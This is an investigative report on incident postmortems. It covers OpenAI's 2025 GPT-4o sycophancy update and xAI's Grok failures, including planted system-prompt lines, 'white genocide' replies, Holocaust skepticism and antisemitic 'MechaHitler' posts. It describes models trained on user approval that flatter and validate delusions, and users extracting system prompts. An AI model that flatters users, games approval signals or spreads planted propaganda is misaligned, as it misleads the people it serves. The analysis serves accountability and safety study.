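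If adding the ratings signal alone produced as much flattery as the full update, the combination would matter less than OpenAI thought. If the flattery persisted without that signal, the ratings were not necessary, or another change could take their place. If each change was harmless on its own and only the full combination failed the test, OpenAI's early assessment would look right. All the versions would have to be tested with the same system prompt, and with memory both on and off.

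OpenAI could also have published the weight of each reward signal and the scores each signal gave to honest and flattering answers to the same questions. Those figures would replace the invented ones in the example above. Neither post includes them, although in 2026 OpenAI did publish measurements from its training when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### The decision to launch

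OpenAI was much more open than Microsoft and Google had been about how its system had passed its checks. It admitted that its launch process had no tests for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. According to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said he respected the decision to state this plainly.

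Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what they call a "vibe check". This time, some testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI then described the release decision, which Lee, Raghavan and Reid had not done in their posts. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from its automated tests and its A/B test. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and it now called that "the wrong call". OpenAI did not mention an internal dispute or the figures on how often users returned, both of which emerged later. But it did admit that it had a warning, if a vague one, and overrode it. Willison thought overriding it was the biggest mistake of the episode.

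The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good. In Meta's experiment, the version that received the most heart reactions also said goodbye excessively. A test that also measured whether the chatbot told people when their plans were bad might have exposed the problem.

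### The promised changes

On May 2, OpenAI promised six changes to its process. The most important was that behavior problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, could now block a launch. The company promised to block a launch based on testers' impressions even when the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, testers' unease about the April update could have stopped it. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase, and to improve its automated and A/B tests. It would measure more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec, and it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

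OpenAI was already adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, but standard tests can miss the problem. Williams and colleagues ran such tests on their manipulative chatbots and often found no change from the original model. The harmful behavior appeared in conversations like those used in training. To catch the April problem reliably, OpenAI would need to test its models on the kinds of personal conversation that its users rate. Volunteer testers may not help much, since some of them may also enjoy flattery.

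None of the six promises concerns the reward signals. On April 29, OpenAI had said it was revising how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and that it would refine its training techniques. In its later account, OpenAI explained the training in more detail but promised no specific change to it. There is a good argument for concentrating on the checks, because a test for flattery works whatever caused it. A company confident about a cause would normally also say how it had dealt with it, but OpenAI was still calling its explanation an early assessment.

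Changing the training may also be difficult. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Goldman that fully fixing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Adler warned Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

The promise about communication is the easiest one for outsiders to check. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had previously attributed its thin release notes to a lack of good methods for tracking subtle improvements. Its later notes are more informative about tone. In the February 10, 2026 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI tells users to expect answers that are "more measured and grounded in tone". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had clarified in the Model Spec how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which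 is close to the problem of April 2025. The notes are much less useful for checking the promise about blocking launches, because a model that is held back after failing a sycophancy test never gets an entry.

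## What OpenAI's account of the flattery left out

In November 2025, six months after OpenAI explained the flattery, The New York Times published its own history of the update, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries agree with OpenAI about the training. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is firmer than OpenAI's early assessment, which blamed several changes.

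The employees' version of the release decision differs more from OpenAI's. The Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, so it is not neutral. But The Wall Street Journal, whose owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI, later reported several of the same things.

### How HH won

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some users. Staff called the winner HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

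In its May account, OpenAI described the final decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. If the Times is right, OpenAI could also have launched one of the other finalists. Nobody has reported how much those versions flattered people, so they may have been no better.

The reward signals may not have been the only source of the flattery, because the contest could also have selected for it. Suppose five finalists are equally good at math and differ only in how much they praise users. If users like praise, the A/B test will select the most flattering finalist, even if none of the reward signals favored flattery. An A/B test used this way is part of the optimization, so it is a poor check on the result.

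### The Slack channel

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did the "vibe check" on HH. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss this behavior as a sycophancy problem.

OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, while the Times describes a Slack channel where it was mentioned. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, because "flagged" may mean a formal entry in the launch review, which a Slack conversation would not be. The order of events is also unclear. The Times describes the channel before the launch decision, but dates neither the channel nor its first mention of sycophancy.

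Even on the most charitable reading, OpenAI's wording was misleading. A reader would conclude that the testers had sensed something odd but hadn't worked out what it was, whereas the employees say the specialists had identified the problem. If they did so before the launch, HH is a weaker example of a missed check, because a check worked and the company overruled it. OpenAI did admit to overruling its testers, but vague unease is much easier to overrule than a specific complaint about behavior the company's own rules forbid.

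OpenAI's promise to block launches on testers' judgment therefore deals with the problem more directly than its promised automated sycophancy test, which would have measured something the Model Behavior team had already noticed. But the promise will only help if somebody in the company is willing to use it against a popular model.

### Coming back every day

OpenAI attributed its decision to "positive signals" from users and listed usage patterns among the measures in its A/B tests. But it didn't mention that people had returned to HH more often, or how much the company cared about that.

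Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was "controversial at the time" because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

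OpenAI calls its goal "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it looks at return visits because a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a fair defense of the measure for most software, since people abandon tools that don't work. But the return rate counts a user who comes back for good advice the same as one who comes back because the chatbot calls him a genius.

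OpenAI had its own evidence that the difference might matter. Its safety staff and researchers at MIT had analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these findings went online in March 2025, a month before HH. The findings don't establish that heavy use does harm, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Three employees also said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI did not do this until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

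OpenAI might have released HH even without the figures showing that it brought people back, because HH also had good automated test results and users preferred its answers. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the return rate caused the launch. It does reveal an incentive that OpenAI's account leaves out, since the company's reason for trusting users over testers was also good for business.

### The version that OpenAI restored

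On April 29, OpenAI announced that people were now using "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Sources disagree about which version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies it as the November 20, 2024 version. The Times identifies it as a late March 2025 update that staff called GG.

The Times is almost certainly right. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-4o on November 20, January 29, March 27 and April 25, then record that the company reverted "the most recent update". Undoing only the April update restores the March 27 version. The confusion may come from the names developers use, because OpenAI had given developers the March version under an undated label and was still planning to release a dated one.

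The date matters because GG was sycophantic too. Two days before OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, Sam Altman posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). eWeek also traced the problem to the March 27 update. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article published under license by To Vima, states that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

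HH was available for only about five days in late April, but there had been signs of trouble before then. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails "got it on our radar".

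OpenAI's phrase "more balanced" is still defensible as a comparison. GG probably flattered people less than HH did, and if the prompts that a hacker extracted are genuine, OpenAI was by then also instructing the model to avoid flattery. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts includes sycophancy scores that would show how much the versions differed. But most readers would have taken the phrase to mean that the problem was over, and Altman's post shows that the company had reason to doubt that it was.

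According to the Times, OpenAI chose GG because the March update had improved ChatGPT's math, science and coding, and going back further would have lost those gains. That may have been a reasonable trade, but OpenAI didn't tell users about it, even though they would be getting the flattery.

The rollback from HH to GG also roughly tested OpenAI's explanation. It removed everything new in April, including the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the model still flattered people. The April changes can explain why HH was worse than GG, but something else must explain why GG flattered people too.

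### Training on what users preferred

The Wall Street Journal reported a likely candidate in December 2025, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The text, which Jonathan Low's blog reposted, describes a training method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned those choices into a signal that it used to train GPT-4o.

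People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning on internal tests. But when OpenAI put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick a winner, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default in May 2024. One person said the effect on daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

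OpenAI had disclosed parts of this in May, when it listed whether users liked the responses among its reward signals and preferences in side-by-side comparisons among its A/B test measures. It never connected the two, and the only signal from users it described in detail was the new one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reader would have thought that a recent addition had disrupted a system that was working well. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o to win users' approval for about a year, and the April update took this further.

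The method is a second reason to distrust the A/B test, because OpenAI used side-by-side choices, like the thumbs ratings, both to train the model and to judge it.

These omissions change the diagnosis the most. OpenAI presented the flattery as a mistake in balancing reward signals, and Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback, according to Georgetown Law. That describes the difference between HH and GG well enough. But OpenAI had been trying to build a chatbot that people like and keep returning to, and the training produced one. Nobody at the company wanted ChatGPT to endorse delusions, but the flattery was an unwanted result of a goal that OpenAI had chosen, and some of its staff had warned about the method. Two days after OpenAI's longer account, Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the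 model* that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem".

The Slack channel and the return rates matter less for this question because they help explain how OpenAI came to release one bad version, HH. A better launch process might have stopped HH, but it would not have helped with GG unless the company had also been willing to give up some popularity.

OpenAI may have had an acceptable reason not to mention LUPO, since companies guard their training methods from competitors. It could still have disclosed that it had trained on users' preferences well before April, which would have helped competitors very little. Guarding trade secrets doesn't explain its silence about GG, because Altman had already discussed the problem in public. It isn't known whether the people who wrote the May account had heard about the Slack channel or the earlier staff warnings.

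### What OpenAI could have tested

The risk of sycophancy was well known outside OpenAI. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used the word "sycophants" for models that tell people what they want to hear. In 2022, Anthropic built a test for sycophancy and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback "does not train away sycophancy and may actively incentivize models to retain it". The test questions are public. OpenAI's own Model Spec tells models "don't be sycophantic" and asks them to respond to people's work like a firm sounding board instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

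OpenAI admitted that its launch process had no sycophancy test but didn't mention that a competitor had built one in 2022. The Times reports that OpenAI was already working on such tests, so it evidently thought them worthwhile and had not finished them in time.

It is less clear that an existing test would have stopped HH. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, thinks OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy" but also asks what they would have shown. A model can stay consistent on political opinions and still overpraise a bad business plan. The most useful comparison would have been to ask GPT-4o the same questions after each update, which could have shown OpenAI whether the flattery was growing and helped it decide how far to roll back.

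OpenAI also wrote that more people were turning to ChatGPT for help with very private matters than a year earlier. That may well be true, but OpenAI's staff had been arguing about emotional dependence since 2020, when an app called Replika was using the company's technology to run AI companions. Some Replika users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model on questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

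### Usage targets after the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Many users disliked GPT-5, which they found cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

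In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. In December, with Google gaining on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red". He asked staff to improve the model through "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena.

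These messages came months after HH, so they can't prove what anyone was thinking in April. They do show that after the flattery, OpenAI was still pursuing daily use and still using people's preferences to get it. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said that the company balances feedback against expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. These measures may be enough. But by OpenAI's account, the primary reward signal was also supposed to act as a check in the April update, and the new feedback helped to weaken it.

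OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said publicly that traffic had dwindled, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials said in internal meetings that the company was finding it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move people to safer models. OpenAI had withdrawn HH nine months earlier, so the officials were worried about more than that one update. Fortune (2026) reports that the remaining users objected to GPT-5.2 partly because its added guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o.

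The courts may eventually produce better evidence. On June 12, 2026, the attorneys general of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). On October 14, eight states sued the company (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups and keeps adding safeguards.

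So far these are allegations, and the lawsuits do not appear to have made public any internal record of the decision to launch HH. Dated messages from the Slack channel would show whether the Model Behavior team had identified the problem before the launch. The A/B results for all the finalists, and a sycophancy test of each, would show whether OpenAI had a less flattering model but chose one that brought more users back instead.

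## February and May 2025: xAI blames unauthorized prompt changes for Grok

In the first half of 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, twice blamed misbehavior by its chatbot Grok on an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Musk promotes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considers "woke". People can chat with Grok privately or tag it in a post on X, Musk's social network, to get a public reply.

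### The instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, and it soon embarrassed its owner. When people asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk and Donald Trump, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). On February 23, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of a new line in Grok's instructions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes it: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Getting hold of the line took little skill. eWeek describes a user who simply asked Grok to "print out all instructions" behind its answer.

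Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the change on X the same day. He told a critic that an employee, thinking it would help, had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Latin Times, 2025). He also wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Nolan's article calls the employee "rogue", but the posts it quotes describe a well-meant mistake.

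Babuschkin added that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that "the system is working as it should", since users had spotted the line and xAI had removed it. But The Decoder reports that xAI's review had missed the change before a larger update went live. The employee's previous job does not explain how a newcomer could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without asking anyone or, if The Decoder is right, why the reviewers missed the change.

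### South Africa in answers about baseball

On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that the country's white farmers are being systematically killed. Police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most are robberies.

According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of the Baltimore shortstop Gunnar Henderson, and Grok gave a figure and then immediately brought up farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, give further examples, including a question about HBO's name changes and a request to explain a message from the pope in terms of the video game Fortnite. Reporters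 for CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) got similar replies using several accounts, so the screenshots were not all fakes. These replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on Thursday it posted a short statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, xAI wrote, "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's bot on X had directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The change violated the company's policies and "core values", and whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompts. xAI had carried out "a thorough investigation" and promised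 three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but it came from a jokey reply that Grok posted about the incident. xAI mentioned employees only when describing the second remedy.

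### How one line can reach every answer

The line that someone added to Grok's system prompt at 3:15 AM in May became part of the text behind every later reply. Most of a system prompt usually has no visible effect on a given reply. An instruction about copyright, for example, makes little difference to an answer about baseball. The May line affected replies on all kinds of topics, possibly because of its wording.

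Zeynep Tufekci, a researcher who studies AI, got Grok to print what it called a verbatim copy of its instructions. The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025) quotes the text, which told Grok to accept "white genocide" as real and to reflect this view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". It also told Grok to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, ask for more primary data and remain skeptical of "mainstream narratives".

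Tufekci thought that an employee had meant to write a rule for questions about South Africa but had botched the first four words, "When responding to queries", so that the rule applied to everything. This is a reasonable guess about the opening, but it doesn't explain the later clause about unrelated queries, which would have Grok do exactly what it did. Either whoever wrote the rule wanted Grok to bring up the subject everywhere, or Grok made up at least that clause.

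One of Grok's other replies suggests that the text it gave Tufekci was close to its real instruction, although language models do invent instructions. On the same day, someone asked Grok whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes the reply, which turned to South Africa and added, "I do not support or condone violence or genocide in any form". Tufekci's text ends with almost the same words. If Grok invented the instruction, the match is a surprising coincidence, although Grok can read posts on X and might have picked up the wording there.

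The way people use Grok on X probably made the problem worse. PolitiFact notes that users often tag it under someone else's post with a question like "is this accurate?" Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried this with a photo she had taken at a dog show, asking, "is this true?" Grok's answer began with the claim of white genocide, according to an AP report in Newsday (2025). The photo contained no obvious claim to check, so the only claim available to Grok may have come from the system prompt.

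The line was more effective at making Grok raise the subject than at making it endorse the claim. Many of Grok's replies called the claim debated, and some pointed out that South African courts had rejected it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions.

### What outsiders worked out before xAI spoke

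Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the subject because the replies kept making nearly identical points, while a chatbot's answers normally vary. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, came closer to identifying the mechanism when he told 404 Media that xAI was probably just putting text about South Africa in front of people's questions. He argued that changing the model itself would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions.

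Guzdial's second argument is weaker than his first. Riedl pointed out that a model can apply a newly learned pattern far too widely if fine-tuning goes wrong. He also mentioned a version of Anthropic's Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic had produced that behavior in 2024 without using a prompt, by finding the activity inside the model that corresponded to the bridge and amplifying it. Grok's off-topic replies alone therefore couldn't show that the prompt was the cause, but they started and stopped so quickly that it was the most likely one.

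Grok's own explanations were poor evidence. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have received an instruction, citing press coverage and X posts. By Thursday morning it was denying this, and after xAI's statement it blamed the rogue employee. While the line was in the prompt, Grok could in principle copy it out, as it could quote a user's message. But nothing suggests that the prompt identified who had edited it or why, so Grok's answers on those points could only be guesses or repetitions of what others had written.

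### What "unauthorized" explains

xAI's account of the mechanism holds up well. People noticed the replies on the day of the change, and the replies stopped after xAI restored the earlier prompt. That is close to a removal test, and a cleaner one than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. It would be cleaner still if xAI had published the old and new prompts side by side to show that nothing else had changed. A developer with access to the same model could also try adding the cause, by inserting Tufekci's text into the published prompt and asking a hundred questions about baseball.

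The lack of authorization does not explain Grok's answers, which would have been the same if a senior manager had approved the line. It helps explain how the line reached the public only if a reviewer would have rejected it. A reviewer may not have, since one reportedly let a similar line through in February.

Calling the change "unauthorized" puts the blame on the employee who made it and, in Coombs's terms, casts the company as that employee's victim. The explanation is also convenient because it limits the problem to one person. A blameless postmortem would instead explain why one person was able to change Grok's public answers in the middle of the night.

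xAI may have described the incident accurately, but nothing it published lets an outsider tell whether the employee acted alone, followed a manager's orders, or skipped a review that everybody skipped. A dated record of the edit and the missing approval, with the employee's name blacked out, would have done much to settle this.

### Speculation about Musk

Many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and has repeatedly promoted the genocide claim. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* sets out the circumstantial case. The day before the change, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, each supposedly representing a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Musk was traveling in the Middle East at the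 time, and 3:15 AM in California was early afternoon in Qatar.

Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof and suggests that employees might have seen Grok contradict their boss and decided to help him. The timing fits that theory just as well, so it is evidence of a motive that many people at xAI could have shared. Babuschkin had explicitly ruled out Musk's involvement in February. The May statement did not mention Musk, but a company may have many reasons for not answering a rumor.

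### Doubts about the Holocaust

On May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok answered about 6 million, attributed the figure to "mainstream sources" and added that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". Historians have abundant primary evidence, including Nazi Germany's own records. The next day, when another user asked about the reply, Grok blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025).

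The claim that a "programming error" caused Grok's Holocaust denial apparently came from the chatbot itself. The Guardian's *Musk's AI bot Grok blames 'programming error' for its Holocaust denial* (2025) quotes only Grok, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the newspaper's questions. Some reports, including DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, attribute the explanation to xAI. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the two incidents were connected.

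xAI's explanation could still be right. The reply's skepticism toward mainstream sources and demand for primary evidence match the instructions in Tufekci's text. The timing fits poorly, though, because the South African replies seemed to have stopped spreading by Thursday. The reply could also have come from the prompt that xAI published that day, which, as AP reported, told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". xAI published those words as Grok's instructions and did not suggest that anyone had added them without permission. If they produced the reply, the fault lay in a prompt that the company endorsed.

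By Sunday, Grok was giving the accepted figure and citing historians. If the approved wording was still in the prompt, this would be evidence against that wording as the cause, but xAI may have changed it or added something else. The company could have settled the matter by asking Grok the same question a hundred times with each version of the prompt.

### What xAI left out

xAI did not say who made the May change, what access that person had, or why they made it. CNN asked whether the employee had lost their job or would be named, and got no reply before publication. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company also didn't explain how the change could at first go unnoticed. No later account appears to have answered these questions.

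xAI presumably knew some of the answers, since it had finished its investigation. It had a good reason to protect the employee's name, and perhaps to keep quiet about how someone had got around the review until it had closed the gap. It is harder to see why it didn't quote the line itself. The line was no longer in use, and Babuschkin had said in February that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

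The statement also didn't mention the February incident. At that time, Babuschkin was satisfied with a system in which users found a bad instruction and xAI removed it, and the reports of his posts mention no change to the review process. In May, users again found the problem first, this time through Grok's posts across X.

Of the three remedies, round-the-clock monitoring addresses this delay most directly. Anyone reading Grok's public replies on Wednesday morning should have noticed the problem quickly. Miller and colleagues had recommended human monitoring for chatbots like Tay eight years earlier. Stricter review is an obvious response to someone circumventing the review process, but xAI gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether it would also catch a line that reviewers see and overlook.

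Publishing its system prompts was the easiest of xAI's promises to verify, and the company began immediately. By November 2025, it was more open about them than most of its competitors. It had published prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models.

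But an employee who evades review has no reason to update the public copy of the prompt. Publication exposes secret edits only if software posts each prompt automatically when it goes live. In July, after xAI blamed another failure on text missing from the published history, Willison noted that the company was still posting prompts by hand. Developers can also steer a chatbot by means other than the prompt. The Decoder found in April that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the main spreaders of misinformation, although according to xAI the prompt had not changed. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about the other methods too.

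Before xAI published its statement, Riedl told 404 Media that if a hidden instruction was the cause, the company had released it without sufficient testing. A short script that asked Grok ten ordinary questions under each new prompt would very likely have caught the May change, if no employee could release a prompt without running the script. xAI did not say whether its additional checks would include such a test.

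## July 2025 to January 2026: xAI blames old code, then users, for Grok

Less than eight weeks after xAI promised stricter review of Grok's system prompt, the chatbot began praising Hitler. This time xAI blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions, rather than an employee. When Grok misbehaved again that winter, Musk and his companies blamed its users.

### From "politically incorrect" to MechaHitler

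Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In June 2025 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of the replies, including claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

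On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice. That weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's published system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By the morning of July 8, Fortune (2025) had reported that users had noticed a shift to the right. Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

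A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg described children killed in a flood at a Texas summer camp as "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot, it named Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The phrase is an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Grok then recommended Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and praised camps as an effective method. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game version of Hitler. According to Maginative, Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

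xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. Within five days, the public had four explanations to choose from.

| Date | Who gave it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Grok, in a post on X | An error "from an earlier model iteration" |
| July 9 | Musk | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate |
| July 12 | xAI | An update had brought back old instructions, and the language model was not involved |
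| July 12 | Musk | Too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level" |

### Old instructions in a new update

xAI's statement is the only postmortem among the four. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces its central claim. xAI traced the posts to a software change "upstream of the @grok bot" and called that change "independent of the underlying language model".

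"Upstream" code runs before the language model does. When somebody tags Grok on X, ordinary software combines the user's post, the posts above it and the system prompt into the model's input. xAI wrote that an update to this software at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 added "deprecated" instructions, which the company had retired but evidently not deleted.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines xAI blamed. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

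According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". This could escalate. If a user tagged Grok in a hateful post, a model that followed the second line would reply in the same tone. The next time someone tagged Grok in that thread, its input would include two hateful posts instead of one.

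xAI apologized, removed the old code, reorganized the software around it, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. It called the episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. By then, xAI had blamed text in Grok's prompt for a public failure three times since February.

### What the ablations can show

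xAI said that it had found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, so this is the removal form of the counterfactual test. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had reported nothing like it in their accounts, and xAI deserves credit both for running it and for quoting the lines, which it had declined to do in May.

xAI gave no numbers, though. It could have reported how many of a hundred replies to the same thread were antisemitic with all three lines in place, with each one removed in turn, and with all three removed. Without those counts, outsiders can't tell whether one line caused most of the antisemitic replies, or whether removing all three stopped them entirely.

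Even perfect ablations would not support xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". They can show that the lines were necessary for the replies, but not that the model's training was unnecessary. Showing that would take a controlled trial of the same lines and threads on other companies' models, and none appears to be public. ChatGPT offers a loose comparison, if the prompt that a hacker said he had extracted in April 2025 is genuine. That prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", which is close to xAI's second line, and ChatGPT flattered people but did not become known for praising Hitler.

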